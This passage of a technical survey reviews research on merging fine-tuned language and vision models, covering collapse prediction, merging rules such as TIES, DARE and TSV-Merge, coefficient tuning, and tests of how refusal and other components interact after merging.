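| (2, −2) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

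The pairs (2, −2) and (4, 0) have the same interference, but averaging erases both changes in (2, −2) and keeps half of the change in (4, 0). The change in (4, 0) may be knowledge that only one specialist has.

To turn interference into a prediction, Lee and colleagues treat each specialist's change as a shared signal plus independent noise with variance v. Averaging K specialists reduces the variance of the noise to v/K, and multiplying the average by a merge coefficient c gives noise with a standard deviation of c · √(v/K). They don't know v, so they use the mean interference Ī over the merged weights in its place:

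score = c · √(Ī/K)

If the three pairs in the table were a model's only weights, Ī would be 3, and at c = 0.5 the score would be 0.5 · √(3/2) = 0.61. Cancellation would account for 44 percent of the interference. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the calculation takes about two minutes on a CPU.

The noise model is rough, because much of the difference between the weight changes of a mathematics specialist and a code specialist comes from what each was trained to learn. The formula also omits any harm from changes that the specialists share. It gives the pair (4, 4) an interference of zero, however much damage a change of 4 does.

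### How well the score predicted collapse

Lee and colleagues evaluated 22 merges of two to eight specialists from four model families. They called a merge destructive if it scored more than 10 points below the base model on six general benchmarks, or if it became very bad at predicting ordinary text. Seven merges were destructive, and the other 15 scored no more than about a point below the base model.

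The threshold was set at 0.0019 using the first nine merges. With c = 0.5, two specialists reach it when their rescaled changes typically differ by about 0.011 per weight. The threshold flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the 15 harmless ones.

The stronger test is the 14 predictions made before the merges were evaluated, 12 of which were correct. Thirteen of these merges are also among the 22. All three merges predicted to collapse did, but two of the 11 predicted to be harmless also collapsed. Predicting that every merge would be harmless would have been correct for nine of the 14.

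All seven destructive merges used Qwen2.5 models, and four of the five flagged ones included one of Qwen's code specialists. The score may work equally well on other model families, but we can't tell from these merges because none from another family collapsed.

The clean split into two groups also depends on the choice of merges. Merging the mathematics and code specialists at c = 0.3 instead of 0.5 produced a model that scored 63.4, between four and five points below the base model. The screening score at that setting is 0.0026, so the threshold flags a moderate loss as well as a total collapse.

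Lee and colleagues then compared the score with other statistics on the same 22 merges. The table shows how often the destructive merge had the higher value across all pairs of one destructive and one harmless merge. A statistic with no predictive power would get 50 percent.

| Statistic | Destructive merge ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Total power, c · √(P/K) | 100% |
| Signal power, c · √(S/K) | 100% |
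| Interference score | 98% |
| Cancellation as a share of interference | 25% |
| Share of power that averaging removes | 8% |

The last two rows measure conflict as a proportion, and both predict merge failure in the wrong direction. Specialists with little training tend to change the weights in unrelated directions, so a large share of a very small change is in conflict. For two task vectors of equal length, averaging removes (1 − cosine)/2 of the power. That is 50 percent for orthogonal vectors but only 37 percent for the mathematics and code specialists, whose cosine was 0.26. Their merge still collapsed because both changes were large.

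Total power is a simpler measure than the interference score. Once the task vectors all have the length of the shortest one, total power is that length squared, divided by the number of weights. In this collection, merges collapsed when even the shortest task vector was long. The smallest total power for a destructive merge was 21 times the largest for a harmless one. But Lee and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, and had used only the interference score to predict them in advance.

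### Collapse without disagreement

The two collapses that the interference score missed show why length matters. One came from merging Qwen's code specialist with its instruction-tuned version, and the other from merging the mathematics specialist with a finance specialist. Both pairs had low interference but high total power. The reported figures imply that at least 98 percent of each pair's total power came from changes the two models shared.

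The two task vectors in the code merge were almost identical, so at c = 0.5 the merge was close to the base model plus half of the code specialist's change. The base model scored 68.1 and the code specialist 64.8, but the merge scored 39.3. Conflict between specialists can't explain this drop. The likely causes are that weights halfway between the base model and the code specialist work badly, or that the merge changed only the feed-forward layers and left the base model's attention layers unchanged.

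This fits what Zhu concluded when erasing the non-additive part of collapsed merges did not repair them. If the separate changes cause the damage, a statistic that subtracts what they have in common can miss it.

The same limitation weakens another of Lee and colleagues' results. They scored 28 pairs of public specialist models, none of which included a code model, and every pair scored below half the threshold. The highest score, 0.00085, was for a reasoning model paired with a model that grades mathematical steps, both descended from Qwen's mathematics specialist. Both of the missed collapses had lower scores than this pair, which is not among the 22 merges they evaluated. Shared ancestry like this is a good reason to check total power too.

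### Training a pair past the threshold

Lee and colleagues also tested whether more training could make a harmless pair destructive. They continued pretraining two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts, and calculated the pair's score at regular intervals.

While the learning rate stayed constant, the score roughly doubled each time the amount of training text quadrupled. After a billion tokens per specialist, the score was 0.0007 and the merged model got 55.4 on the evaluation, close to the base model's 56.1. By extrapolation, the pair would have reached the threshold at about 7.5 billion tokens.

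They then raised the learning rate fivefold and trained for another billion tokens. The score rose to 0.0052, and the merged model fell to 35.8, as they had predicted. Both specialists still became better at predicting text in their own domains, so testing only the specialists would have shown steady improvement.

The experiment doesn't separate the effects of disagreement and length, because the faster training presumably increased both. It also evaluated no merges between 0.0007 and 0.0052, the range around the threshold. But it shows that a team can make its specialists unmergeable while improving them, and that tracking these statistics during training can give a warning.

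### Predicting accuracy instead of collapse

In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how much of each specialist's skill a merge will keep, using 28 measures of how two models relate. They fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP on each of 20 image classification tasks, merged all 190 pairs with five methods, and recorded each merged model's accuracy as a share of the specialists' accuracy.

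For each merging method, they fitted a weighted sum of the measures to rank the pairs as accurately as possible, then tested it on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual results ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and the size of the model. Squaring these values shows that the predictions explained between 20 and 49 percent of the variation in results. That is enough to help decide which pairs to try first, but not to approve a merge without testing it.

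The most stable predictor was the distance between the two models' gradients. To calculate it, the developer uses ten examples per task to work out how further training would change each specialist's weights. Pairs with similar gradients merged better under all five methods. Leaving out the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 on one model and 0.13 on the other, while leaving out the simple comparisons of task vectors, such as cosine and distance, lowered it by only about 0.01.

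Merging tended to work better when the main input directions overlapped more, the opposite of what we would expect if overlap simply caused interference. The weight given to each measure also varied between merging methods, so a score fitted to plain averaging may not suit TIES.

Zhou and colleagues describe the stable measures as necessary but not sufficient for a good merge. Correlations of this size don't show that the measures are necessary, since many pairs must have merged better or worse than expected from their measures. Zhou and colleagues also argue that success depends on the partner, while Rahamim and colleagues think it depends mainly on the component and on what the base model has already learned. But the distance between two gradients is large whenever one of them is large, so a measure that compares two models can still mostly reflect one of them.

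In one result that agrees with Lee and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found that a larger distance between task vectors predicted worse merges under every method. For two specialists, the mean interference is, apart from the rescaling, the squared distance between their task vectors divided by four times the number of weights, so it also increases with distance.

Cao and colleagues used language models and again measured how much worse the merged model performed than the specialists. This loss had almost no correlation with sign conflict, cosine similarity or two measures of magnitude difference between the weight changes. It correlated strongly with the similarity of the specialists' hidden states, the internal activations they produce on the same inputs.

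Some tasks failed under every merging method tested. Averaging eight specialists built on a 14-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy on WNLI, a yes-or-no test of what a pronoun refers to, from 84.5 to 12.7 percent. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so the merged model was probably applying the wrong rule or giving answers in the wrong form.

In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the geometry of weight changes is of little use for predicting interference. They trained adapters on different topics from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and merged two or three at a time. They compared plain averaging with a rule that averages the directions of the changes separately from their lengths. On Llama-3.1-8B, both rules scored 0.53 percent when merging pairs. Cosine similarity predicted how closely the two rules agreed, but not how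 well the merged model performed.

This is weak evidence about cosine similarity. The model without topic adapters scored about 0.7 percent on the three topics with a reported baseline, so the merged models had kept essentially nothing from the adapters, and no statistic could have predicted differences between them. The comparison of merging rules isn't very informative either, because if two adapters have equal lengths, both rules change the weights in the same direction and differ only in the size of the change.

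### Why the studies disagree

These studies seem to contradict one another partly because they predict different things.

| Study | What it predicts | Models | Most useful predictor | Poor predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Collapse below the base model | Language models | Size of the weight changes | Sign conflict |
| Cao and colleagues | Loss relative to the specialists | Language models | Similarity of hidden states | Sign conflict, cosine |
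| Zhou and colleagues | Accuracy relative to the specialists | Image classifiers | Distance between gradients | Effective rank |
| Zhu and colleagues | Non-additive outputs | Language models with adapters | Kind of task | Cosine, sign conflict, overlap |

A merge can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. For example, if two components cancel each other perfectly, their effects are additive and the merged model scores the same as the base model, but it has lost both skills.

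The studies also cover very different ranges of length. Lee and colleagues included both lightly fine-tuned models and models with extensive further pretraining, whose scores differ by a factor of more than 2,000, so length was bound to matter. Zhu and colleagues gave all their adapters the same training and then rescaled them to equal length, so length could not explain any differences between them. Rahamim and colleagues likewise found that length predicted little among adapters that each taught a single fact. Length can therefore be the best predictor of collapse but useless for choosing between similar adapters.

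### A screening order

A developer can run the checks from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Confirm that all the components share a base model, tokenizer and architecture, and stop if they don't. Look up whether any of them share a more recent ancestor.
2. Measure the length of each task vector. If the lengths differ greatly, decide whether to rescale them before going further.
3. Calculate total power and the interference score with the exact rescaling, coefficient and layers planned for the merge. Treat a high value of either as a warning.
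4. Check the cosine for values near 1 or well below zero. Don't reject a merge because of sign conflict alone.
5. If several merges remain and some examples are available, compare gradients or hidden states to decide which to build first.

The 0.0019 threshold applies only to Lee and colleagues' merging formula. A developer who uses another formula needs to compare the values with those of earlier merges whose outcomes are known. Total power has no published cutoff, so it requires the same comparison.

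One response to a warning is to lower the coefficient c. The interference score is proportional to c, so lowering it from 0.5 to about 0.22 would bring the mathematics and code merge below the threshold, but would also weaken whatever the components learned. Other options are to use a rule that removes most of the averaged change, such as the PRISM merge rule of Lee et al., or to mix the components' outputs instead of merging their weights.

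If the weight changes pass the screen, the merged model will probably score near or above its base model on general benchmarks, but a pass doesn't show that the merge has kept the specialists' skills. One of the harmless merges combined a mathematics specialist with a role-playing one and scored 68.1, the same as the base model.

Passing the screen is also no evidence of safety. Another harmless merge combined a Japanese-language model with Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful content. The merged model scored 60.0, compared with 60.2 for the base model, but Lee and colleagues did not test whether it could still recognise harmful content. They say that merged models need separate safety evaluations, and these require testing the merged model's behaviour.

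## Scaling and merging the components

Components that pass the screen can still lose most of what they learned if the developer scales or combines them badly. A sensible procedure has four steps:

1. For adapters, multiply each pair of factors B and A to get the full weight change.
2. Compare the lengths of the weight changes, and shrink any that are much longer than the others.
3. Choose a merging rule, with plain averaging as the baseline.
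4. Build the merge at several values of the merge coefficient, and test every component's skill on held-out data each time.

Most research concerns the merging rule. In several experiments, though, the lengths and the coefficient changed the result at least as much.

### Multiply adapters out before averaging

It is tempting to average all the Bs and all the As separately because the result is the same size as one adapter. For two adapters, this gives

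½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) + ¼(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The correct average is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Averaging the factors separately gives each adapter's product a weight of ¼ instead of ½, and adds the cross products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ mentioned in the first section.

Suppose one adapter copies input 1 to output 1 and the other copies input 2 to output 2. The correct average adds half of each input to the matching output. Averaging the factors instead adds a quarter of each input to both outputs, mixing the inputs in a way neither adapter learned.

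The factors also aren't unique. Reversing the signs of both B and A leaves their product unchanged, so the factors of two identical adapters stored with opposite signs would average to zero. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) warns of this cancellation and rotates the factors into a common orientation before averaging them. The product of the averaged factors still mixes parts of different adapters.

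*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which merges models to suit individual users, still averages the factors by default. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) works through the same algebra and merges the products instead.

It is less clear how much damage the cross products do. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merging the factors separately lowered performance by more than 10 percent on average, and attributes the drop to the cross products. But Pulici, Chu and colleagues (*Mostly Reading*, 2026) found little harm after correcting the scale. They trained one adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles and merged up to 32 at a time. Dividing each sum of N factors by √N instead of N gives every adapter's own product its proper weight of 1/N, although the cross products remain.

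With at least four adapters, these merges kept 95 to 101 percent of the specialists' scores on questions about an article in the prompt. Averaging the products and compressing the result kept 93 to 99 percent. The test is not very sensitive, because even an adapter trained on an unrelated article kept 88 to 97 percent. Still, some of the damage blamed on cross products may come from the scaling error.

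Both problems are easy to avoid. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) stacks the A factors vertically and places the B factors side by side, with the merge weights multiplied into them. The product is exactly the weighted sum of the adapters' updates, but two rank-16 adapters become one of rank 32. If the merged adapter has to keep the original rank, the developer can average the products and keep only the largest singular components, a baseline that *Latent Merger* (2026) uses. A developer who adds the result directly to the base weights can ignore rank.

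### Averaging, TIES and DARE on four weights

Suppose a code component and a refusal component change the same four weights. The table shows what different rules do with their changes.

| Change | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code component | 6 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Refusal component | 2 | −5 | 1 | 3 |
| Plain sum | 8 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |
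| TIES, keeping half | 6 | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| DARE, one random draw | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed three steps:

1. Trim each component by keeping only its largest changes. Keeping half leaves (6, 4, 0, 0) for code and (0, −5, 0, 3) for refusal.
2. Elect a sign for each weight by comparing the total positive change with the total negative change. At weight 2, −5 beats 4.
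3. Average only the remaining changes that have the elected sign, which gives (6, −5, 0, 3).

TIES keeps the full size of a change that only one component makes, whereas averaging halves it. But at weight 2, TIES discards the code component's change of 4, and the calculation doesn't show whether the code skill depends on that change. TIES can also produce a longer or shorter vector than averaging. In this example its vector is almost twice as long, so comparing the two rules at the same coefficient would also compare changes of different sizes.

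In the original tests, eleven specialists performed about as well with only the largest 20 percent of their changes as with all of them. On the language model T5-Large, tuned TIES averaged 76.9 percent, compared with 73.3 for tuned task arithmetic and 88.8 for the separate specialists. On the smaller T5-Base with default settings, TIES (20 percent kept, coefficient of 1) scored 69.7 and task arithmetic (coefficient of 0.4) scored 73.2.

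*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced DARE (drop and rescale), which drops each change at random with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). In the table, p is 0.5. The random draw kept weights 1 and 4 of the code component and weights 1 and 3 of the refusal component, which gives (12, 0, 0, 2) and (4, 0, 2, 0) before averaging. Another draw would give a different merge, but the mean of the merges over many draws approaches the plain average.

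In the original experiments, even after DARE removed 90 percent of a specialist's weight changes, the model's internal representations had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those from before the removal. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) explains that each output sums so many changes that the random errors mostly cancel.

DARE works less well when the changes are large, because its errors grow with them. Dropping 90 percent of a vector's entries and rescaling the rest makes the vector about √10, or 3.2, times as long. For two equally long vectors with a cosine of 0.26, like the mathematics and code specialists whose merge collapsed, DARE should produce a merged change 2.85 times as long as the plain average, which is the ratio Lee and colleagues measured. Their DARE merge scored 30.0 on six general benchmarks, compared with 49.5 for plain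 averaging. Dropping only half of the changes raised the score to 39.2.

### When refusal overwrote harm grading

In July 2026, Choudhary and colleagues gave equal weight to two safety specialists built on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, and merged them using four rules. One specialist graded the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and the other refused harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The one rule not described above, SLERP, interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line.

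They then repeated the experiment with a refusal specialist trained on about 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, to match the size of the grading specialist's training set. The table gives the percentage of prompts graded correctly and the percentage of attacks refused.

| Model | Grading, full data | Refusal, full data | Grading, matched data | Refusal, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 0.3 | 28.7 |
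| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

With the full data, every merge kept most of the refusals, but none graded more than 12.9 percent of prompts correctly. Guessing would score about 25 percent if the four levels were equally common. The merged models also answered fewer harmless prompts, 73 to 81 percent compared with the base model's 93 percent.

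The two task vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.011, so they were nearly orthogonal and did not oppose each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times longer than the other in every layer. When two orthogonal vectors differ in length by a factor of 4.5, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the longer one and only 0.22 with the shorter one.

TIES clearly favours the longer vector. It trims each component separately, but when two components would move a parameter in opposite directions, the sign election usually keeps the larger change. It kept the refusal component's change in 73.5 percent of these conflicts. A plain average preserves exactly half of the grading component's change, however long the refusal vector is, although the refusal vector can still dominate the model's behaviour.

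The matched-data experiment only partly supports the explanation based on length. With less training data, the refusal specialist changed only 0.002 percent of weights by more than 0.002, down from 0.10 percent. Yet grading under plain averaging fell slightly, from 12.7 to 10.5 percent, when it should have recovered if length were the whole problem. DARE with TIES recovered some grading, but its refusal rate dropped almost to the base model's. The shorter refusal vector also came from a weaker specialist, so the experiment changed both length and skill.

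A more direct test would rescale the original refusal vector to the length of the grading vector and merge the two again. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this test and tried only equal weights. Testing the grading specialist alone at half strength would also help, because if it fails there, dilution is enough to explain the result.

The low grading scores may also exaggerate what the merged models lost. The base model scored 0.3 percent, far below chance, so it was probably not answering in the required format. A merged model that recognises a dangerous prompt but refuses it instead of grading it would also score zero. One specialist had learned to grade harmful prompts and the other to refuse them, and a single response can't easily do both.

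### Shrinking long vectors and sharpening uncertain models

In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of task vector length more directly. They merged versions of CLIP, each fine-tuned on one of eight image classification tasks. For each merge, they trained one version with ten times the learning rate of the others, which made its task vector five to seven times longer.

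In a separate experiment, they trained all eight specialists with label smoothing, which teaches a model to put slightly less than full probability on the correct answer. The table gives the merged models' average accuracy for the smaller of the two CLIP versions tested. The specialists averaged about 90 percent and the original model 47.3 percent. The TSV-Merge method separates the components' main directions.

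| Merging rule | Ordinary specialists | One long vector | Long vector after DisTaC | Low confidence | Low confidence after DisTaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 70.4 | 63.6 | 70.0 | 51.0 | 63.6 |
| TIES | 74.0 | 59.1 | 73.1 | 54.5 | 68.7 |
| TSV-Merge | 83.3 | 72.2 | 82.9 | 60.7 | 81.5 |

When one task vector was longer than the rest, TIES dropped 15 points and fell below task arithmetic, which it had previously beaten. Low confidence lowered performance even more, although the specialists were as accurate as before. This is probably because a low-confidence model's logit for the correct answer is only slightly higher than its logit for the runner-up. If merging shifts the logits by 2 in favour of the wrong answer, it will overturn a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5.

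DisTaC repairs the specialists before the merge. For a long vector, it works as follows:

1. The developer shrinks the vector to the average length of the others.
2. The shrunken model trains briefly to reproduce the original specialist's output probabilities on unlabelled examples.
3. A penalty keeps its weights close to where they were after shrinking.

In the experiments, about 100 training steps restored the specialist's accuracy. To correct low confidence, DisTaC keeps the task vector's length unchanged and divides the student's logits by 10 before comparing its probabilities with the original specialist's. The student can match them only by producing larger logits, which makes it more confident once the division is removed. Yoshida and colleagues recommend correcting the merged model's overconfidence afterwards by dividing its logits by a suitable number. This doesn't change which answer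 ranks first.

They also advise shrinking the longer vector instead of stretching the shorter one. Their specialists stayed accurate over a wide range of reductions, but tripling a vector's length made every specialist worse than the original CLIP model.

All of these tests used image or text classification. Sharpening a language model that writes free text might make its responses less varied or strengthen its mistakes, and shrinking a refusal vector could make the model less safe. Developers should therefore retest each component after adjusting it. Applying DisTaC to the Gemma refusal specialist would be a good test of the length explanation, but neither group has reported doing so.

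### Separating directions and forcing orthogonality

TSV-Merge applies a singular value decomposition to each layer of each task vector and keeps only the largest components, half of them when merging two specialists. It then replaces the directions it kept with the nearest set that is orthogonal across tasks, so that two tasks don't use the same direction for different purposes, and recombines them. On the eight image tasks it beat task arithmetic by 13 points, so separating directions can help when the tasks are distinct.

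The evidence for orthogonality as a general remedy is weaker. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) enforced it on pairs of adapters for an image generator, each trained to depict one object or animal. A random mask let at most one adapter contribute at each position in a layer's output, so their contributions could not overlap. The paper compared this method with simple addition and with independent random masks for each adapter, which could overlap.

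Participants judged which image showed both concepts better, and preferred simple addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3 percent of cases. That alone isn't evidence against orthogonality, because both kinds of random mask lowered image quality. In the fairer comparison between the two kinds of mask, the orthogonal version won only 52.7 percent of the time, so removing the overlap evidently made little difference.

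Adapters are often nearly orthogonal without any intervention, but they can still merge poorly. Among the 150 Wikipedia adapters, cosine similarity averaged 0.0066 and never exceeded 0.013. Pulici and colleagues tested whether the merged adapters could recall facts without the article in the prompt. Merges of 16 or more kept only 12 to 16 percent of the specialists' improvement over the base model, with uncertainty ranges that included zero. A single adapter trained on all the articles kept 94 percent. Dilution could explain much of the loss, since each adapter in a merge of 16 contributes only a sixteenth of its change.

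In *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025) summed nearly orthogonal GPT-2 Small adapters for mathematics, medicine and finance. Compared with training on the combined data, summing the mathematics and medicine adapters gave 9 percent lower perplexity, which means the model predicted text better. Perplexity was 5 percent higher with the mathematics and finance adapters, 28 percent higher with finance and medicine, and 50 percent higher with all three.

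The pairs with lower cosines did better, but three pairs are too few to establish a trend. Perplexities of 439 and 483 for mathematics and medicine also suggest that neither model predicted the text well. Orthogonality seems worth trying when merging several distinct tasks, but it can't replace testing the merge.

### A rule for merges that would collapse

The PRISM merge rule of Lee et al. is for merges whose interference score is above the screening threshold. It averages the rescaled task vectors first and then removes most of the average:

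1. For each layer, it sets a threshold equal to σ · √(2 ln n), where σ² is the layer's mean interference and n is its number of weights. With 100 million weights, the threshold is about 6σ.
2. It sets average changes smaller than the threshold to zero and moves the rest toward zero by the threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, a change of 0.03 becomes 0.01 and a change of 0.015 disappears.
3. If fewer than 0.1 percent of the changes in a matrix survive, it lowers the threshold until about that many do.
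4. It multiplies the result by the merge coefficient and adds it to the base model.

The table shows the results for the mathematics and code specialists built on Qwen2.5-7B. MATH is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Six general benchmarks | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.0 | 38.2 | 56.7 |
| Mathematics specialist | 61.5 | 53.6 | 34.1 |
| Code specialist | 64.8 | 41.4 | 59.8 |
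| Plain averaging | 49.5 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| TIES | 61.1 | 24.6 | 17.7 |
| PRISM merge rule | 67.8 | 30.2 | 51.2 |

The rule prevents the collapse, but it doesn't produce a model with both skills. The merged model scores 23 points below the mathematics specialist and 8 below the base model on MATH, and it also scores below the base model on HumanEval. With a different prompt format, it solves 65.9 percent of HumanEval problems, compared with the base model's 62.8 percent, a difference of five problems out of 164. For most purposes, the base model would give the developer a similar result.

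The interference calculation also probably doesn't matter much here. In this merge, the 0.1 percent minimum took effect in every layer, so doubling or tripling the threshold gave exactly the same model. As the first section described, shrinking the whole average to the same length avoided the collapse equally well. The model merged with the rule solved six more HumanEval problems than the uniformly shrunk one in the format where the rule did better, so choosing which changes to keep may give a small advantage.

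A developer shouldn't use the rule on a merge that already works. In a merge of two reasoning and instruction-following specialists built on Llama-3.1-8B, plain averaging scored 62.6 and the rule scored 59.6. The base model scored 59.3, so the rule lost nearly all of the improvement from averaging.

Lee and colleagues therefore recommend plain averaging below the screening threshold. To keep knowledge that only one specialist has, they also switch the rule off when cancellation makes up less than a tenth of the interference. This preserved the gains of some harmless merges, but it did not repair the two collapsed merges that the interference screen had missed.

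### Do merges of public checkpoints improve on the base model?

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, asked whether merging helps when the components were not chosen to fit together. They collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each base model, they merged random selections of these versions and tested the results on 16 general benchmarks. The table gives the average change from the base model in percentage points.

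| Checkpoints merged | Task arithmetic | TIES | TSV-Merge | Iso-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −1.41 | −0.47 |
| 4 | +0.50 | +0.14 | −1.75 | −1.23 |
| 12 | +1.02 | +0.13 | −2.36 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic, which here means plain averaging, was the only one of these rules with a notable gain. It beat the base model 49 percent of the time with two checkpoints and every time with six or more. Individual checkpoints beat their base model a quarter of the time, so the gains from merging didn't come simply from checkpoints that already performed well in general.

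Hitit and colleagues also report that these merges usually beat the best individual checkpoint. That comparison can't be right as stated, because in their results between 17 and 75 percent of the individual checkpoints beat the "best" one.

Iso-C's poor results may be partly due to scale. Iso-C decomposes the combined weight change and replaces all of its singular values with their average, so that no direction dominates. Values of 8, 3 and 1 become 4, 4 and 4, which reduces the length of the change from 8.6 to 6.9. Averaging the singular values never lengthens the change, but the Iso-C merges moved several times further from the base model than the averages did. They must have started from a longer vector, probably the sum of the changes instead of their average.

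Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that scale matters. Their Iso-C merge of the mathematics and code specialists scored 29.3 with a coefficient of 0.5 but 66.6 with a coefficient of 0.1. Hitit and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 for Iso-C and TSV-Merge, so their comparison doesn't show how well either method would do with a suitable coefficient.

They suggest that these methods struggle because random checkpoints have no clear division of tasks. They also merged three mathematics and three medical checkpoints. The combined merge did about as well in each field as a merge of that field's checkpoints alone. This is encouraging, but the experiment compares merges only with other merges. The scores would also be similar if averaging had weakened every component until the model was close to its base.

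The study measures gains across 16 general benchmarks, whereas a developer may need a merge to preserve particular skills. A one-point gain on those benchmarks doesn't show how merging affects refusals, and a merge could be useful without any such gain. The results do suggest starting with plain averaging and switching to a more elaborate rule only if it does better on the developer's own components.

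### Sweeping the coefficient for every component

A coefficient that suits one merging rule or set of components can be far too large for another. Hitit and colleagues found that averages of 12 checkpoints performed about equally well at every coefficient from 0.1 to 1.9. When they summed the changes instead, accuracy fell quickly as the coefficient rose, because a coefficient of 1 for the sum is equivalent to 12 for the average. They chose a coefficient of 0.1 for TIES, which is a tenth of its original default.

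Lee and colleagues' results for the mathematics and code merge show how sensitive a difficult merge can be to the scaling coefficient, which here multiplies the averaged change.

| Coefficient | Averaging, general | Averaging, MATH | TIES, general | TIES, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63.4 | 29.0 | 66.1 | 30.2 |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 5.8 | 61.1 | 24.6 |
| 0.7 | 35.1 | 0.0 | 49.3 | 10.0 |
| 1.0 | 28.8 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 0.0 |

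Lowering the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the average's general score by 14 points, slightly more than switching to TIES at 0.5 did. But even at 0.3, both merges scored below the base model's 38.2 on MATH, so a developer who looked only at TIES's general score of 66.1 would think the merge had come closer to succeeding than it had.

The developer should therefore measure how much of each component's improvement survives:

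share kept = (merged score − base score) / (specialist score − base score)

In the averaged Gemma merge, this gives 88 percent for refusal and 16 percent for grading. The mean of 52 percent hides the poor grading result, so the developer should choose the setting by its worst component or set a minimum for each component. If a specialist barely beats the base model, the share becomes unstable and the raw scores are more informative.

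If one component stays weak at every shared coefficient, the developer can give each component its own coefficient. Trying five values for each of two components takes 25 merges instead of five. The merges are quick to build but take time to test, and the highest of the 25 scores will overstate how good that merge is. If all 25 were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest would be about 4 points too high on average. The developer should choose the coefficients on one set of held-out examples and report the result on another.

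## Testing the merged model for hidden conflicts

A merged model can pass the tests a developer used to choose its coefficients and still fail on prompts those tests left out. For example, a code benchmark contains no dangerous requests and a refusal benchmark contains little code, so the two together barely test dangerous coding requests. Comparing the merged model with its components shows where the components interact, and behavioural tests show whether the interaction matters.

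### Comparing four models on one prompt

The first section described how to compare a merge with its base model and with each component alone on the same prompt. Suppose the prompt is a borderline coding request, A is a code component, B is a refusal component, and every response starts with either "Sure" or "Sorry". The table gives each model's log-odds for "Sure", ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the response starts with "Sure".

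| Model | Log-odds of "Sure" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 50% |
| A alone | +2 | 88% |
| B alone | −1 | 27% |
| Additive prediction | +1 | 73% |
| Merge | −0.5 | 38% |

The additive prediction is 2 + (−1) − 0 = 1, which is the product rule for combining policies, applied to a single token. The merged model's value is 1.5 lower, so the two weight changes together have an effect that neither has alone. Whether that effect is harmful depends on the request, since the merged model does better than predicted if the user wanted malware.

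When tested alone, each component has to have the same strength as in the merge. If the merge is a plain average of two specialists, A and B, then "A alone" means the base model plus half of A's task vector. Using the full specialist would confuse the effect of halving A's task vector with an interaction between A and B.

Zhu and colleagues extend this comparison to all possible next tokens. They measure the distance between two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Their interaction ratio is

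average JSD(merge, additive prediction) / average JSD(merge, base model)

They average the numerator and denominator over all prompts before dividing, so a single prompt on which the merged model barely differs from the base model can't dominate the result. In the example, the numerator is 0.065 and the denominator is 0.0076, so the ratio is about 850 percent, which is so large because the merged model ended up close to the base model. In their experiments the ratios were mostly between 2 and 40 percent, but even there a high ratio can come from either a large interaction or a merge that changed little.

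### How the interaction depends on the prompt

For the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained three adapters per task on Qwen2.5-1.5B, each with a different random seed, and rescaled all task vectors to the same length. They merged each pair at 36 combinations of coefficients from 0.2 to 1.2 and measured the first token of the response on 60 prompts of each kind. The table compares two merges that share a code adapter.

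| Prompts | Merge | JSD from prediction | JSD from base | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code and mathematics | 0.0035 | 0.140 | 2.5% |
| Code | Code and safety | 0.0166 | 0.197 | 8.5% |
| Mathematics | Code and mathematics | 0.0023 | 0.081 | 2.9% |
| Mathematics | Code and safety | 0.0055 | 0.186 | 3.0% |

The code rows show the six-point difference mentioned in the first section. On mathematics prompts the ratios are nearly equal, but the interaction is 2.4 times as large for the code-and-safety merge. The ratios match only because that merge also moved 2.3 times as far from the base model, so "no difference on mathematics prompts" refers to relative size.

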